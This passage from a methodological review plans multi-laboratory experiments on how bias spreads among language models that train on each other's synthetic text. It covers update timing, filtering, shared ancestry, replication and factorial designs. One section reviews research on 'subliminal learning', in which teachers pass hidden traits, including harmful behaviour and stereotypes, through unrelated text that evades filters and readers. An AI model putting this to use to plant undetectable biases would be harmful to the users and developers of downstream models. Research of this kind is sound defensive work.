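| A first | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| B first | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.40 |

After one round, A looks twice as biased if it goes first as it does if B goes first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that two models reach the same stable point in any order if neither responds too strongly to changes in the pair. Let *s* be the most that either model can move when the pair changes by one unit. For simultaneous updates, it is enough that 2*s* is below 1, so *s* must be below 0.5. Their condition for every possible order is stricter:

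*3s / (1 − s) < 1*

This requires *s* to be below 0.25. The stricter limit comes from the method of proof and does not mean that staggering is less stable. A large enough share of human data also guarantees convergence, but the required share depends on the models.

As a default, simultaneous updates are easier for several laboratories to reproduce than staggered ones. One staggered comparison, run in both orders, would show whether timing matters. Without a rule for the order of updates, the generator that trains fastest will tend to go first, so its size or its laboratory's hardware will affect the results. This effect may last longer when data accumulates, because the pool keeps the early outputs.

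### Selection

Developers rarely train on everything a generator produces. Users post the outputs they like, and developers filter what they collect. Either step can change the bias in the training data even if the generator has not changed.

*Preference ranking* can turn a slight preference into a large skew. In the standard model that Zhang and colleagues use, the chance that a user picks an output is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward, a score for how much the user likes it. Suppose users compare two biographies of a woman and slightly prefer the one without qualifications, perhaps because it is shorter. If the difference in reward is 0.5, they choose it 62% of the time. If half of the generated biographies mention qualifications, 44% of the chosen ones do. If a generator then learns only from the chosen biographies and the process repeats, that share falls to 38% and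 then 32%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) establishes the general result for a single model. Whether ranking adds or removes bias therefore depends on what users prefer.

Filters compare synthetic text with a reference, and a narrow reference can undo the benefit of accumulating data. Qiao and colleagues analysed a developer that keeps only the samples closest to a target drawn from its own limited data, as a hospital or bank might if it can't share records. Even when the developer accumulates everything it selects, the model's centre moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes a single target point, which makes its filter harsher than most. In the researchers' experiments, institutions that built a joint reference without exchanging raw data lost less diversity.

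A filter can also improve a model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a test on a pool of 32,768 original images, 10,000 synthetic ones and 10,000 new real ones. A rule based on entropy, a measure of variety, selected 40,000 images from the pool, and the model trained on them beat both the original model and one trained on 40,000 images chosen at random. A random choice keeps about 19% synthetic images, but the rule may have kept a different share. Laboratories should therefore record the mixing fraction both before and after selection.

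*Correctness checks* remove false statements but cannot detect a missing qualification unless they are designed to. They can also add bias. If a reference database covers fewer women, and so confirms 90% of men's biographies but only 60% of women's, a pool that was half women becomes 40% women after the check.

*Removing detected AI text* should lower the mixing fraction, and Xie and Hu list watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a model's output, as one way to do it. If only some developers use watermarks, the filter also changes the graph. Suppose A takes half its synthetic text from B and half from C, and the filter catches 80% of B's text and none of C's. B's share of the remaining synthetic text drops to 17%. A detector that mistakes one group's writing for AI text would remove that writing too.

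Generation settings are an easily overlooked form of selection. Xie and Hu note that a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, prunes rare content before any filter is applied. The right control for every selection rule is a random selection of the same size, with the same share of human-written text. Otherwise the laboratory can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of having less text or a different mixture.

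### When poorly served users supply less data

Users can also change the training data by leaving. If a company's model writes worse biographies of women, women may stop using it, and the next training set will contain fewer of their requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this process in single models in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it later learns from.

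They used three tasks, each with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of prompts: continuing right- or left-leaning news articles, answering factual or creative requests, and solving easy or hard mathematics problems. In the news task, each round had 5,000 examples, and the disadvantaged share fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. (The paper's main text gives the opposite starting split, but its table and schedule agree on 40%.) A classifier then measured how many continuations of 1,000 balanced articles leaned right. Llama-3.1-8B started at 55.9% and ended as follows:

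| Training method | Human text, falling share | Synthetic text, falling share |
|---|---|---|
| Each model continues from the last | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Each model restarts from the original | 60.9% | 64.9% |

Synthetic text clearly added to the slant, especially when training continued from the previous model. Wang, Cai and colleagues also conclude that the loss of users speeds up this growth, but their evidence is weaker. Their ordinary loop reused the same prompts, while the loop with a falling disadvantaged share used new ones. With Llama-2-7B, a third loop with new prompts and a constant share ended at 74.6%, compared with 74.0% for the falling share and 70.6% for the ordinary loop. The new prompts could therefore explain the whole difference between the ordinary loop and the one with the falling share. When the disadvantaged share started at 20%, the loop with the falling share ended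 highest, but only by 1.5 points, about the sampling error for 1,000 articles.

In mathematics, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy fell, so this was hardly an improvement. Accumulating data slowed the growth of the slant in the news task but didn't reverse it, and kept the preference for factual answers close to its level with human data. The team's own remedy was to generate several answers per prompt, score them for quality and fidelity to the human original, and take extra examples from the disadvantaged group. It worked best of five methods on the news task and second best on the creative one. In a preliminary test, training the model to prefer the better-written of two answers, regardless of politics, slightly reduced the slant, from 63.1% at the start to 61.3%.

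The main limitation is that the researchers set the disadvantaged group's share in advance instead of letting people leave, so it would have fallen even if the model had served that group perfectly. A joint experiment could compare a constant share, a scheduled decline and a decline that depends on the measured gap. For example, if 90% of men and 80% of women return after each round, the share of women falls from 50% to 47% after one round and to 24% after ten. If the decline depends on the gap, an intervention that closes the gap also stops the decline, which a fixed schedule can't show.

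With several companies, users who leave one may move to another. Women who give up on A may switch to B, which makes A's data more skewed and B's less so, while the ecosystem as a whole loses no users. Wang, Cai and colleagues added text from a second model in one test, but that model never learned from the first. They write that work on multi-model loops "would greatly benefit from coordinated, community-wide efforts".

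## Choose the generators and account for shared ancestry

Researchers may learn little about competing companies if their generators are nearly the same model, even if they get the graph, the mixing fraction and the timing right. Counting the generators won't show how similar they are, since sixteen copies of one small model score the full sixteen on the diversity index that Hodel and West used.

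### What a group of generators is worth

A better count comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had language models bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions, and calculated how many independent forecasters each group was worth. For N models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number is

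*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

If the models err independently, ρ is 0 and the group counts in full. If they always err together, ρ is 1 and the whole group counts as one. Separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, and models from different families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) had 0.40. The formula then gives these effective numbers:

| Models in the group | Copies of one model | Different families |
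|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Extra copies soon add almost nothing. In the betting experiment, forty copies of Llama did no better than a single one.

These correlations come from two-option questions with a right answer. Models could make independent errors on such questions and still share a tendency to leave out women's qualifications, so a joint experiment should calculate ρ from its own bias test before the first round.

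### Changing one thing at a time

Generators from different developers usually differ in several ways at once. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell which difference matters. Some differences are easier to isolate than others.

| Difference | How to vary it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (the random numbers a model has before any training) | Same design and text, new random seed | Published labels can be wrong |
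| Pretraining data | Same starting weights, different text | Few public models allow it |
| Size | Same text, larger model | The starting weights have to change too |
| Architecture | Same text, similar size, new design | The starting weights have to change too |
| Alignment training | The same model before and after one step | Accuracy may change as well |
| Prompt | Same model, new instructions | May alter only the strength of a bias |
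| Sampling temperature | Same model and prompt, new setting | High settings reduce accuracy |

Research models make the first two rows practical. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models, that share starting weights but received their training text in different orders. They also used OLMo models trained on different collections of text. They found that some published Pythia variants labeled as having different starting weights had not used different seeds, so they had to train replacements. A laboratory should compare the weight files itself before relying on such labels.

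The cleanest test of alignment training compares two checkpoints of one model. Begin and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open model, before and after training it to favour preferred answers. The error correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Chat models may therefore be less varied as a group than the models they came from. But the same kind of training can also reduce a bias. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average bias of 0.35 in instruction-tuned models and 0.43 in base models.

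Prompts and temperature are the easiest to change. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without hurting accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Neither method is a substitute for using different models. In the *Scalable Entity-Based Framework* tests, rewording the prompts made biases somewhat stronger or weaker but never reversed their direction, so three personas on one model will probably be biased in the same direction.

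Another option is to swap two factors at once. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, and trained all four combinations with three random seeds each. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a decision. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The swap doesn't show which part of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and text. But the design would suit biographies well, with two base models, two sets of human biographies and three seeds making twelve generators.

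### The same bias without any exchange

Suppose generators A, B and C are fine-tuned from the same base model, each on its own set of biographies. If the base model tends to describe nurses as women, all three generators will too, even if none has trained on the others' output. This *shared ancestry* can also come from data, since models with different bases may have learned the same stereotype from the same web pages.

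*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from competing developers on the features of 300 writing systems. Although there was no known exchange between the models, all four tended to wrongly attribute the same features to scripts and to miss the same features. After adjusting for how common each feature is, the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.91 for wrongly attributed features and 0.94 for missed ones.

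The necessary control is an isolated run of the same generators, with the same human data, mixing fraction and number of rounds as in the linked ecosystem. Here is an invented result for the share of nurses described as women:

| | A | B | C | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 75% | 90% | 30 points | 75% |
| After five rounds, linked | 74% | 78% | 82% | 8 points | 78% |
| After five rounds, isolated | 70% | 78% | 86% | 16 points | 78% |

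The exchange accounts for only 8 of the 22 points by which the range narrowed. In the last row, the range narrowed by 14 points without the exchange, perhaps because all three generators drifted back towards their common base, and the mean rose by the same 3 points. Without that row, a researcher would credit the exchange with all of the narrowing and the rise in the mean.

The control can't undo exchange between models before the experiment. Recent models may already have learned from each other's text on the web, and both ecosystems start with whatever the models learned that way. Generators pretrained on text from before the chatbots avoid most of this problem. Pythia is one, since its training collection dates from 2020.

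Laboratories also need to know which generators are related, but public records often don't show this. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parentage, and nobody verifies the existing entries. Their tool looks for ancestry in the weights instead. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated a model's fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models in its benchmarks. It also classed distilled models as unrelated, which is correct for weights, so a finding of no relation doesn't rule out inheritance through training data.

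### How alike are current models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%. Sharing a developer or an architecture each added about 7 or 8 points on the second leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both failed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

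According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The best-known evidence for open-ended writing is from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and compared the meanings of the answers numerically, as in the Bitcoin experiment. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%. They suggest that shared data or contamination with synthetic text may have caused this, but they can't test either explanation because developers keep training details private.

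Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers were originally compared with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues treated as high. Pairs in the original data passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how much of the similarity is peculiar to models.

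Correlated errors have a similar problem, because all models tend to miss hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But when they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed independent, and the correlation between them appeared only as other companies' models were added. This happens because the method rates a question as hard when every model in the sample makes the same mistake on it.

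An experiment with three related generators would have this problem, so it should estimate difficulty from a larger, outside set of models. The isolated control also helps because linked and isolated generators face the same prompts. Difficulty and wording should therefore affect both, and much of their effect should cancel out in the comparison.

Similar models don't always share a particular bias. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026), three small classifiers shared over 94% of the inputs that exposed bias in them, but the generative models shared only nine. General similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to whether two generators start with the same gender gap.

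### Traits that travel in unrelated text

Shared ancestry may also affect what passes between generators when they exchange text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, a teacher that favoured owls wrote only number sequences. After training on them, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers and worked mathematics problems.

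Students picked up the preference only from teachers with the same base model or a closely matched one. The team's theorem may explain why. If teacher and student start from identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any material will move in a compatible direction and almost always improve on whatever the teacher was learning. This guarantee does not extend to models that start from different weights.

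Later work has relaxed this condition. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
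| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly help the trait pass between models in Pythia, but it can pass without them. They seemed to matter less in OLMo, where models that shared only their pretraining text passed on slightly more of the trait than models that shared only their starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of finished text, being the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. Most of these tests used very small models and harmless preferences, and the largest cross-model effects in Pythia often followed training so long that it damaged the student's general ability.

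The direction of exchange also mattered. With the probability-based method, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Two models may transfer very different amounts of bias to each other, even if the interaction graph gives both directions equal weight.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to an internal direction that is partly specific to each model, which would explain why the effect weakens between models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026),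 one of three models barely showed the effect.

The existing result closest to what a joint experiment would study concerns social stereotypes. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained student models on stories written by deliberately biased teacher models, after filters had removed references to the groups concerned. They then asked the students questions that the given information could not settle, so naming any group was a mistake. Averaged over four stereotypes, the bias score of Mistral-7B rose by 19.3 points with text from its own model family and by 6.6 with text from a Llama model. OLMo-2-7B's score rose by 13.5 points with text from its own family but fell by 2.7 with Llama's.

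So a social bias can cross between model families, though on average it did so in only one of the two students. Ordinary loops may behave differently from this test, since text from an unmodified teacher lowered a Llama student's bias score by 3 to 8 points. The kind of text also matters. Mathematics problems had almost no effect, but biographies are much closer to stories than to mathematics problems.

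### Why reading the text is not enough

If a bias can pass through text that never mentions it, reading the text can't show that it is safe. Deleting the obvious words doesn't help much. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) excluded a favoured name from what the student was trained to predict, but the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average. None of the checks he tried before training was reliable for traits in pretrained language models.

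Statistical tests on a whole dataset identify bias better than readers do. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared biased datasets with clean answers to the same prompts. With clean answers from the same generator, their best method found a topic related to the bias in 97% of cases, with 7% false alarms. When they treated the generator as unknown, as it would be in a scraped pool, detection fell to 57% and false alarms rose to 11%. Detection is difficult partly because generators express the same bias in different vocabulary. For a slant towards the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 tended to use words like "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma tended to use "antiques" and "vintage".

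The screening test by Cho and colleagues flagged none of 12 neutral datasets and 15 of 24 biased ones, but it caught only one of the six with a gender bias. Its users also have to specify which bias to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method without this requirement. It searches for the instruction that best explains a dataset, and it identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes succeeded on data from which the student had learned nothing, so finding a trace of a bias in a dataset doesn't prove that the bias was passed on.

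The only convincing test is to train the receiving generator on the source's text and compare it with an identical generator trained on text from an unbiased version of the source. The comparison should cover more than the source's known bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquire related traits, which often grow more than the teacher's own trait. A generator trained on text with a hidden bias about nurses might therefore change most in how it describes midwives.

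### Open weights or access through an API

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and offer the model only through an API, a service that takes requests and returns answers. In a feedback experiment, this difference affects almost every control described so far.

| Need | Open-weight model | API-only model |
|---|---|---|
| The same version in every laboratory | Share one file and its checksum | Depends on the versions the provider offers |
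| Retraining every round | Any method the laboratory can afford | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and on its settings |
| Checking ancestry | Compare weights | Rely on what the provider discloses |
| Repeating the work years later | Keep the file | Impossible once the provider retires the model |

Retirement has already made one replication in this field hard to interpret. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which is no longer available. *Reproducing and Evaluating* had to use Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models instead, and it is unclear whether its different results reflect the models or a weakness in the original finding.

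Terms of use are a separate obstacle. Developers already fight over training on other models' outputs, as the accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot show. Before collecting any text, each laboratory should read the current terms on the provider's own site and keep a dated copy. It should check whether it may train on the outputs, whether the terms treat research differently from building a competing product, and whether it may share the text with its partners. Licences for downloadable models can also set conditions, so they need the same check.

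A loop makes this harder with every round. By round 2, C may be training on text from B, which learned from A's text, and C's laboratory has to find out whether A's terms still apply. If the terms are unclear, the laboratory should get written permission before training C.

Open-weight generators are the sensible choice for the loop itself. An API model can supply text from outside the loop, without ever being retrained, if its terms allow this. The laboratories would collect that text once, record the model version, prompts and settings, and use the same archived copy in every replicate. The copy would remain usable after the provider withdrew the model.

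## Plan runs that can detect an effect and trace its source

Once the laboratories have chosen their generators, they have to decide how many ecosystems to run and under which conditions. With too few runs, they could miss a real spread of bias or mistake random variation for one. Even with a clear result, they won't know which generator the bias came from, so they also need runs that trace its source.

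### The whole ecosystem is one replicate

Suppose a laboratory runs one ecosystem of four generators for ten rounds and measures the qualifications gap in each generator after every round. It has 40 measurements but only one replicate. Because the generators train on each other's text, one unlucky sample in round 2 can raise most of the later measurements.

Biologists have the same problem with animals that share a cage. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can receive a treatment independently of the others. When every mouse in a cage eats the same experimental diet, the unit is the cage. The ecosystem is likewise the unit for generators, because all the generators in it share one interaction graph and affect each other's training data.

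Counting dependent measurements as independent ones is *pseudoreplication*. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found it in 46% of sampled experiments that treated parent animals and examined their offspring. Only 22% clearly replicated the correct unit.

The mistake can produce many false findings. Suppose two conditions don't differ, and any two measurements from the same ecosystem have a correlation of 0.5. A test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. It will find one about 20% of the time if the laboratory treats the four generators' final gaps as independent, and about two-thirds of the time if the laboratory treats all 40 measurements as independent.

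To avoid this, the laboratory can summarize each ecosystem with one number per measure, such as the change in the average gap over ten rounds, and compare those numbers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this for computing experiments in general. The worst generator's gap and the spread across generators are separate measures, each with one value per ecosystem. Results from individual rounds still show how a bias develops, but they are repeated measurements of one run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from a training run the same way.

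*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) replicated a whole system of interacting models. It ran a simulated technology forum, populated by language model agents, 30 times with different random seeds and calculated its confidence intervals from the 30 complete runs.

Each replicate needs fresh randomness, and changing the order of the training text supplies much of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the text order changed between runs, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Laboratories that start every replicate from the same published model can therefore vary the text order instead. They should also draw new human biographies for each replicate, because otherwise their results may hold only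 for one collection.

### How many replicates

An experiment's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, comparing two conditions takes roughly

*replicates per condition = 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²*

Here Δ is the true difference between the conditions and σ is the standard deviation between replicates of the same condition. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations therefore takes about 25 replicates per condition. Eight per condition would detect it only about a third of the time.

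Xiangyu Wang compared one GPT-2 source with five, using eight replicates per condition, and estimated an effect of about this size. That comparison was more likely to detect the effect because it paired ecosystems by random seed and measured the effect in standard deviations of the paired differences. For a paired effect of 0.8, eight pairs give about a 50% chance of detection and 15 give 80%. Pairing takes little extra effort, but it helps only if the shared seed keeps the two ecosystems similar.

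Planning a joint experiment around an effect of 0.8 would be optimistic. Wang's 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 3.6 perplexity points, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would take four times as many replicates, or about 100 per condition.

The other number in the formula, σ, is the spread between runs, which is easy to confuse with the spread across prompts within one run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns against substituting the second for the first. It calculates that, at its measured spread between runs, establishing a gain of two percentage points would take about a hundred runs per condition, while a gain of five points would take 16.

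The difference matters especially for measures of bias. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On recordings similar to the training data, the error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points between runs. For Black speakers in another collection, the group the model served worst, it varied by 4.68 points, while the confidence interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide.

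Testing on more people does little to reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the single-run interval became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. They also calculated that detecting a change of 0.5 in the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups' error rates would take five seeds per condition for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These figures come from six runs and are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but a joint experiment clearly can't reuse σ from a different measure. It also can't reuse σ from a different training set, because the seed's influence shrank on most measures when the team roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied.

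A laboratory can estimate σ from pilot runs, but three runs are too few. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that interval, the number of replicates per condition needed to detect a five-point difference ranges from 4 to 482. Ten pilot runs would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

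The pilots also have to run for the full number of rounds. In Wang's single-model runs on wholly synthetic text, the standard deviation of perplexity across three seeds was 0.17 after the first synthetic round, 1.19 after the fifth and 3.65 after the seventh. A replicate count based on a one-round pilot would have been far too low.

### Six variables in 32 conditions

Several of the earlier choices about generators and data flow might affect how bias spreads. A laboratory could test them one at a time, but each comparison would need its own replicates, and none would show whether one choice changes the effect of another. A *factorial* experiment varies them together. Here is one possible set of six variables:

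| Variable | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction graph | Ring | Shared pool |
| Mixing fraction | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic text | Latest round only | Sample from all rounds |
| Timing | Simultaneous | Staggered |
| Selection | Random | Preference ranking |
| Generators | Same base model | Different families |

Six variables with two settings each have 64 combinations. A *half-fraction* design runs 32 of them, for example those with an even number of variables at their second setting. Of these 32, one has none at the second setting, 15 have two, 15 have four and one has all six.

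In this half, each setting of each variable appears in 16 conditions, with the other five variables balanced across them. The average effect of the mixing fraction is the mean result of the 16 conditions at 0.9 minus the mean of the 16 at 0.5. Every ecosystem contributes to the estimate for every variable, so factorial experiments can work with few replicates per condition. CADIO, a New York University centre that promotes these designs, says their power depends on the total number of observations at each setting.

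With only 32 conditions, some effects produce identical patterns in the results. The joint effect of two variables, such as selection and timing, looks the same as the joint effect of the other four. A design's *resolution*, R, describes which effects can be confused in this way. According to Purdue University's *Statistics 514* (2006), an effect involving *i* variables never shares its pattern with one involving fewer than R − *i*. Here R is 6, so researchers can separate all 15 pairwise interactions from each other and from the effects of single variables, but they have to assume that four-way interactions are negligible. They can't distinguish a three-way interaction from the interaction of the other three variables.

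Other fields use the same design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on six changes to the feedback that accompanies clinical audits. ENACT randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible combinations, so each combination had only about 20 people. The organisers planned for 90% power to detect an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five design choices for small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two training runs per combination.

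With four replicates per condition, the half-fraction needs 128 ecosystems. The table compares it with an experiment that runs all 64 conditions 25 times. Both designs use four generators and ten rounds, and the counts exclude the initial training on human text. The last three rows give the smallest effect that each design can detect with 80% power, measured in units of the standard deviation between replicates.

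| | Half-fraction, 4 replicates | All conditions, 25 replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 32 | 64 |
| Ecosystems | 128 | 1,600 |
| Trainings | 5,120 | 64,000 |
| Average effect of one variable | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Change in one variable's effect when another changes | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Difference between two particular conditions | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If the gap varies by 4 percentage points between replicates, the half-fraction can detect a variable that changes the gap by 2 points on average. The half-fraction costs less than a twelfth as much as the larger design, but it can't reliably show that one particular combination is worse than another unless they differ by about 8 points.

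An average effect can also mislead. Suppose preference ranking raises the gap by 0.6 standard deviations in the ring and lowers it by 0.6 in the shared pool. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who checked only the average would conclude that ranking is harmless. The interaction is 1.2 standard deviations, which the half-fraction could detect.

Estimating 6 average effects and 15 interactions requires 21 tests. At the 5% level, about one will look significant even if no variable has an effect. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests guards against this but raises the smallest detectable average effect from 0.5 to about 0.7 standard deviations. The laboratories would lose less power by choosing two or three main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

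The isolated controls, which show how much bias would grow without exchange, need separate runs. The graph and the timing don't affect isolated generators, so the other four variables give 16 combinations. Four replicates of each add 64 ecosystems and 2,560 trainings, bringing the total to 7,680 trainings.

With very small models, the computing time is manageable. Wang's 1,280 trainings of GPT-2 took about 25 hours on one graphics card, or just over a minute each. At that rate, the half-fraction would take 100 hours and the larger design 52 days. If each training took three hours, the two designs would need about 15,000 and 192,000 GPU-hours, and most laboratories would look for a design that needs less computing.

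### Simulations, retrieval and small models

A Gaussian model, a bell curve refitted in each round to samples from other curves, takes the least compute of any stand-in for a generator. A laptop can simulate thousands of ecosystems of these models. To check its power calculation before any real training begins, a laboratory can add an effect of known size to the simulation and count how often its planned analysis detects that effect.

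Gaussian models are less reliable for predicting what language models will do. In the simulation by Wang, Pang and colleagues, each model had the same fixed set of bell curves and could change only the curves' weights, and the models became almost identical. The chat models in the Bitcoin experiment did not converge completely. The team suspects that language models keep some differences whatever text they are given, in which case the simulation overstates how similar they become.

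Retrieval avoids training but still uses real language models. The Bitcoin experiment took about eight hours, so 128 ecosystems of that size would take roughly 1,000 hours on the same hardware. Retrieval could be a good way to compare graphs or try out measures, but not to test whether a bias outlasts the text that caused it.

Small models are the closest substitute because they go through the whole loop, but the results may depend on model size, as they did in Hodel and West's experiment. A sensible plan is to run the half-fraction with small models, then repeat a few conditions with larger ones, including some in which the small models showed no effect.

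### Forecasting six rounds from one

Another way to save computing time is to predict a long run from many short ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied a single line of models, each trained from scratch on 128 examples, some of them fresh real data and the rest generated by the previous model. A small share of the real data belonged to a rare group. A run counted as a failure if, after six rounds, the model generated the most typical members of that group less than half as often as they occurred in the real data.

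The method separates the effects of chance from those of learning. Chance determines how many rare examples enter the next training set, and probability theory gives the exact odds. Suppose a training set has 40 human-written biographies, drawn from a population in which 5% describe male midwives, and 88 biographies written by a model that describes male midwives 2% of the time. The set will contain 3.8 biographies of male midwives on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.98⁸⁸, or about 2%.

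Nobody can calculate how a neural network will respond to those examples, so the team measured it. They trained many models for one round on sets with different numbers of rare examples and recorded how often each model generated the rare group. They then combined the two parts:

*risk of failure after six rounds = μ × P₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × h*

Here μ lists the probability of each number of rare examples in the first training set. Each P is a table of the probabilities of moving from one number to another in a single round, and h lists the probability that a model fails when trained on each number of rare examples.

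Zhang, Du and Luhan fixed their forecasts before running the full six rounds to check them. They tested ten kinds of generator on artificial two-dimensional data, often adding random noise to the synthetic examples. For nine kinds, the forecast risk differed from the observed failure rate by 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampling method, the difference was 16.38 points. Its outputs strayed further from the real data every round, until 47% of those on the rare group's side were outliers. The forecast had assumed that a generator responds to a given training count in much the same way in every round.

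They also tested the method on small pictures of T-shirts and bags. Without added noise, its predictions differed from the observed failure rate by an average of 3.35 points across 16 settings, not much more than the 2.77 points expected from the limited number of full runs. A version that used 5,694 trainings had an error of 3.96 points, compared with 6.36 points for interpolating between full six-round runs, which used 18,816 trainings.

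The single-round method does bring a saving, but it still needs a few pilot runs of several rounds to supply realistic synthetic examples. It also needs new measurements when the treatment of the data changes. For example, measurements made without noise predicted a failure rate of 8.8% in a noisy condition where the true rate was 35.4%. To forecast the effect of preference ranking, a laboratory would have to train models on ranked text.

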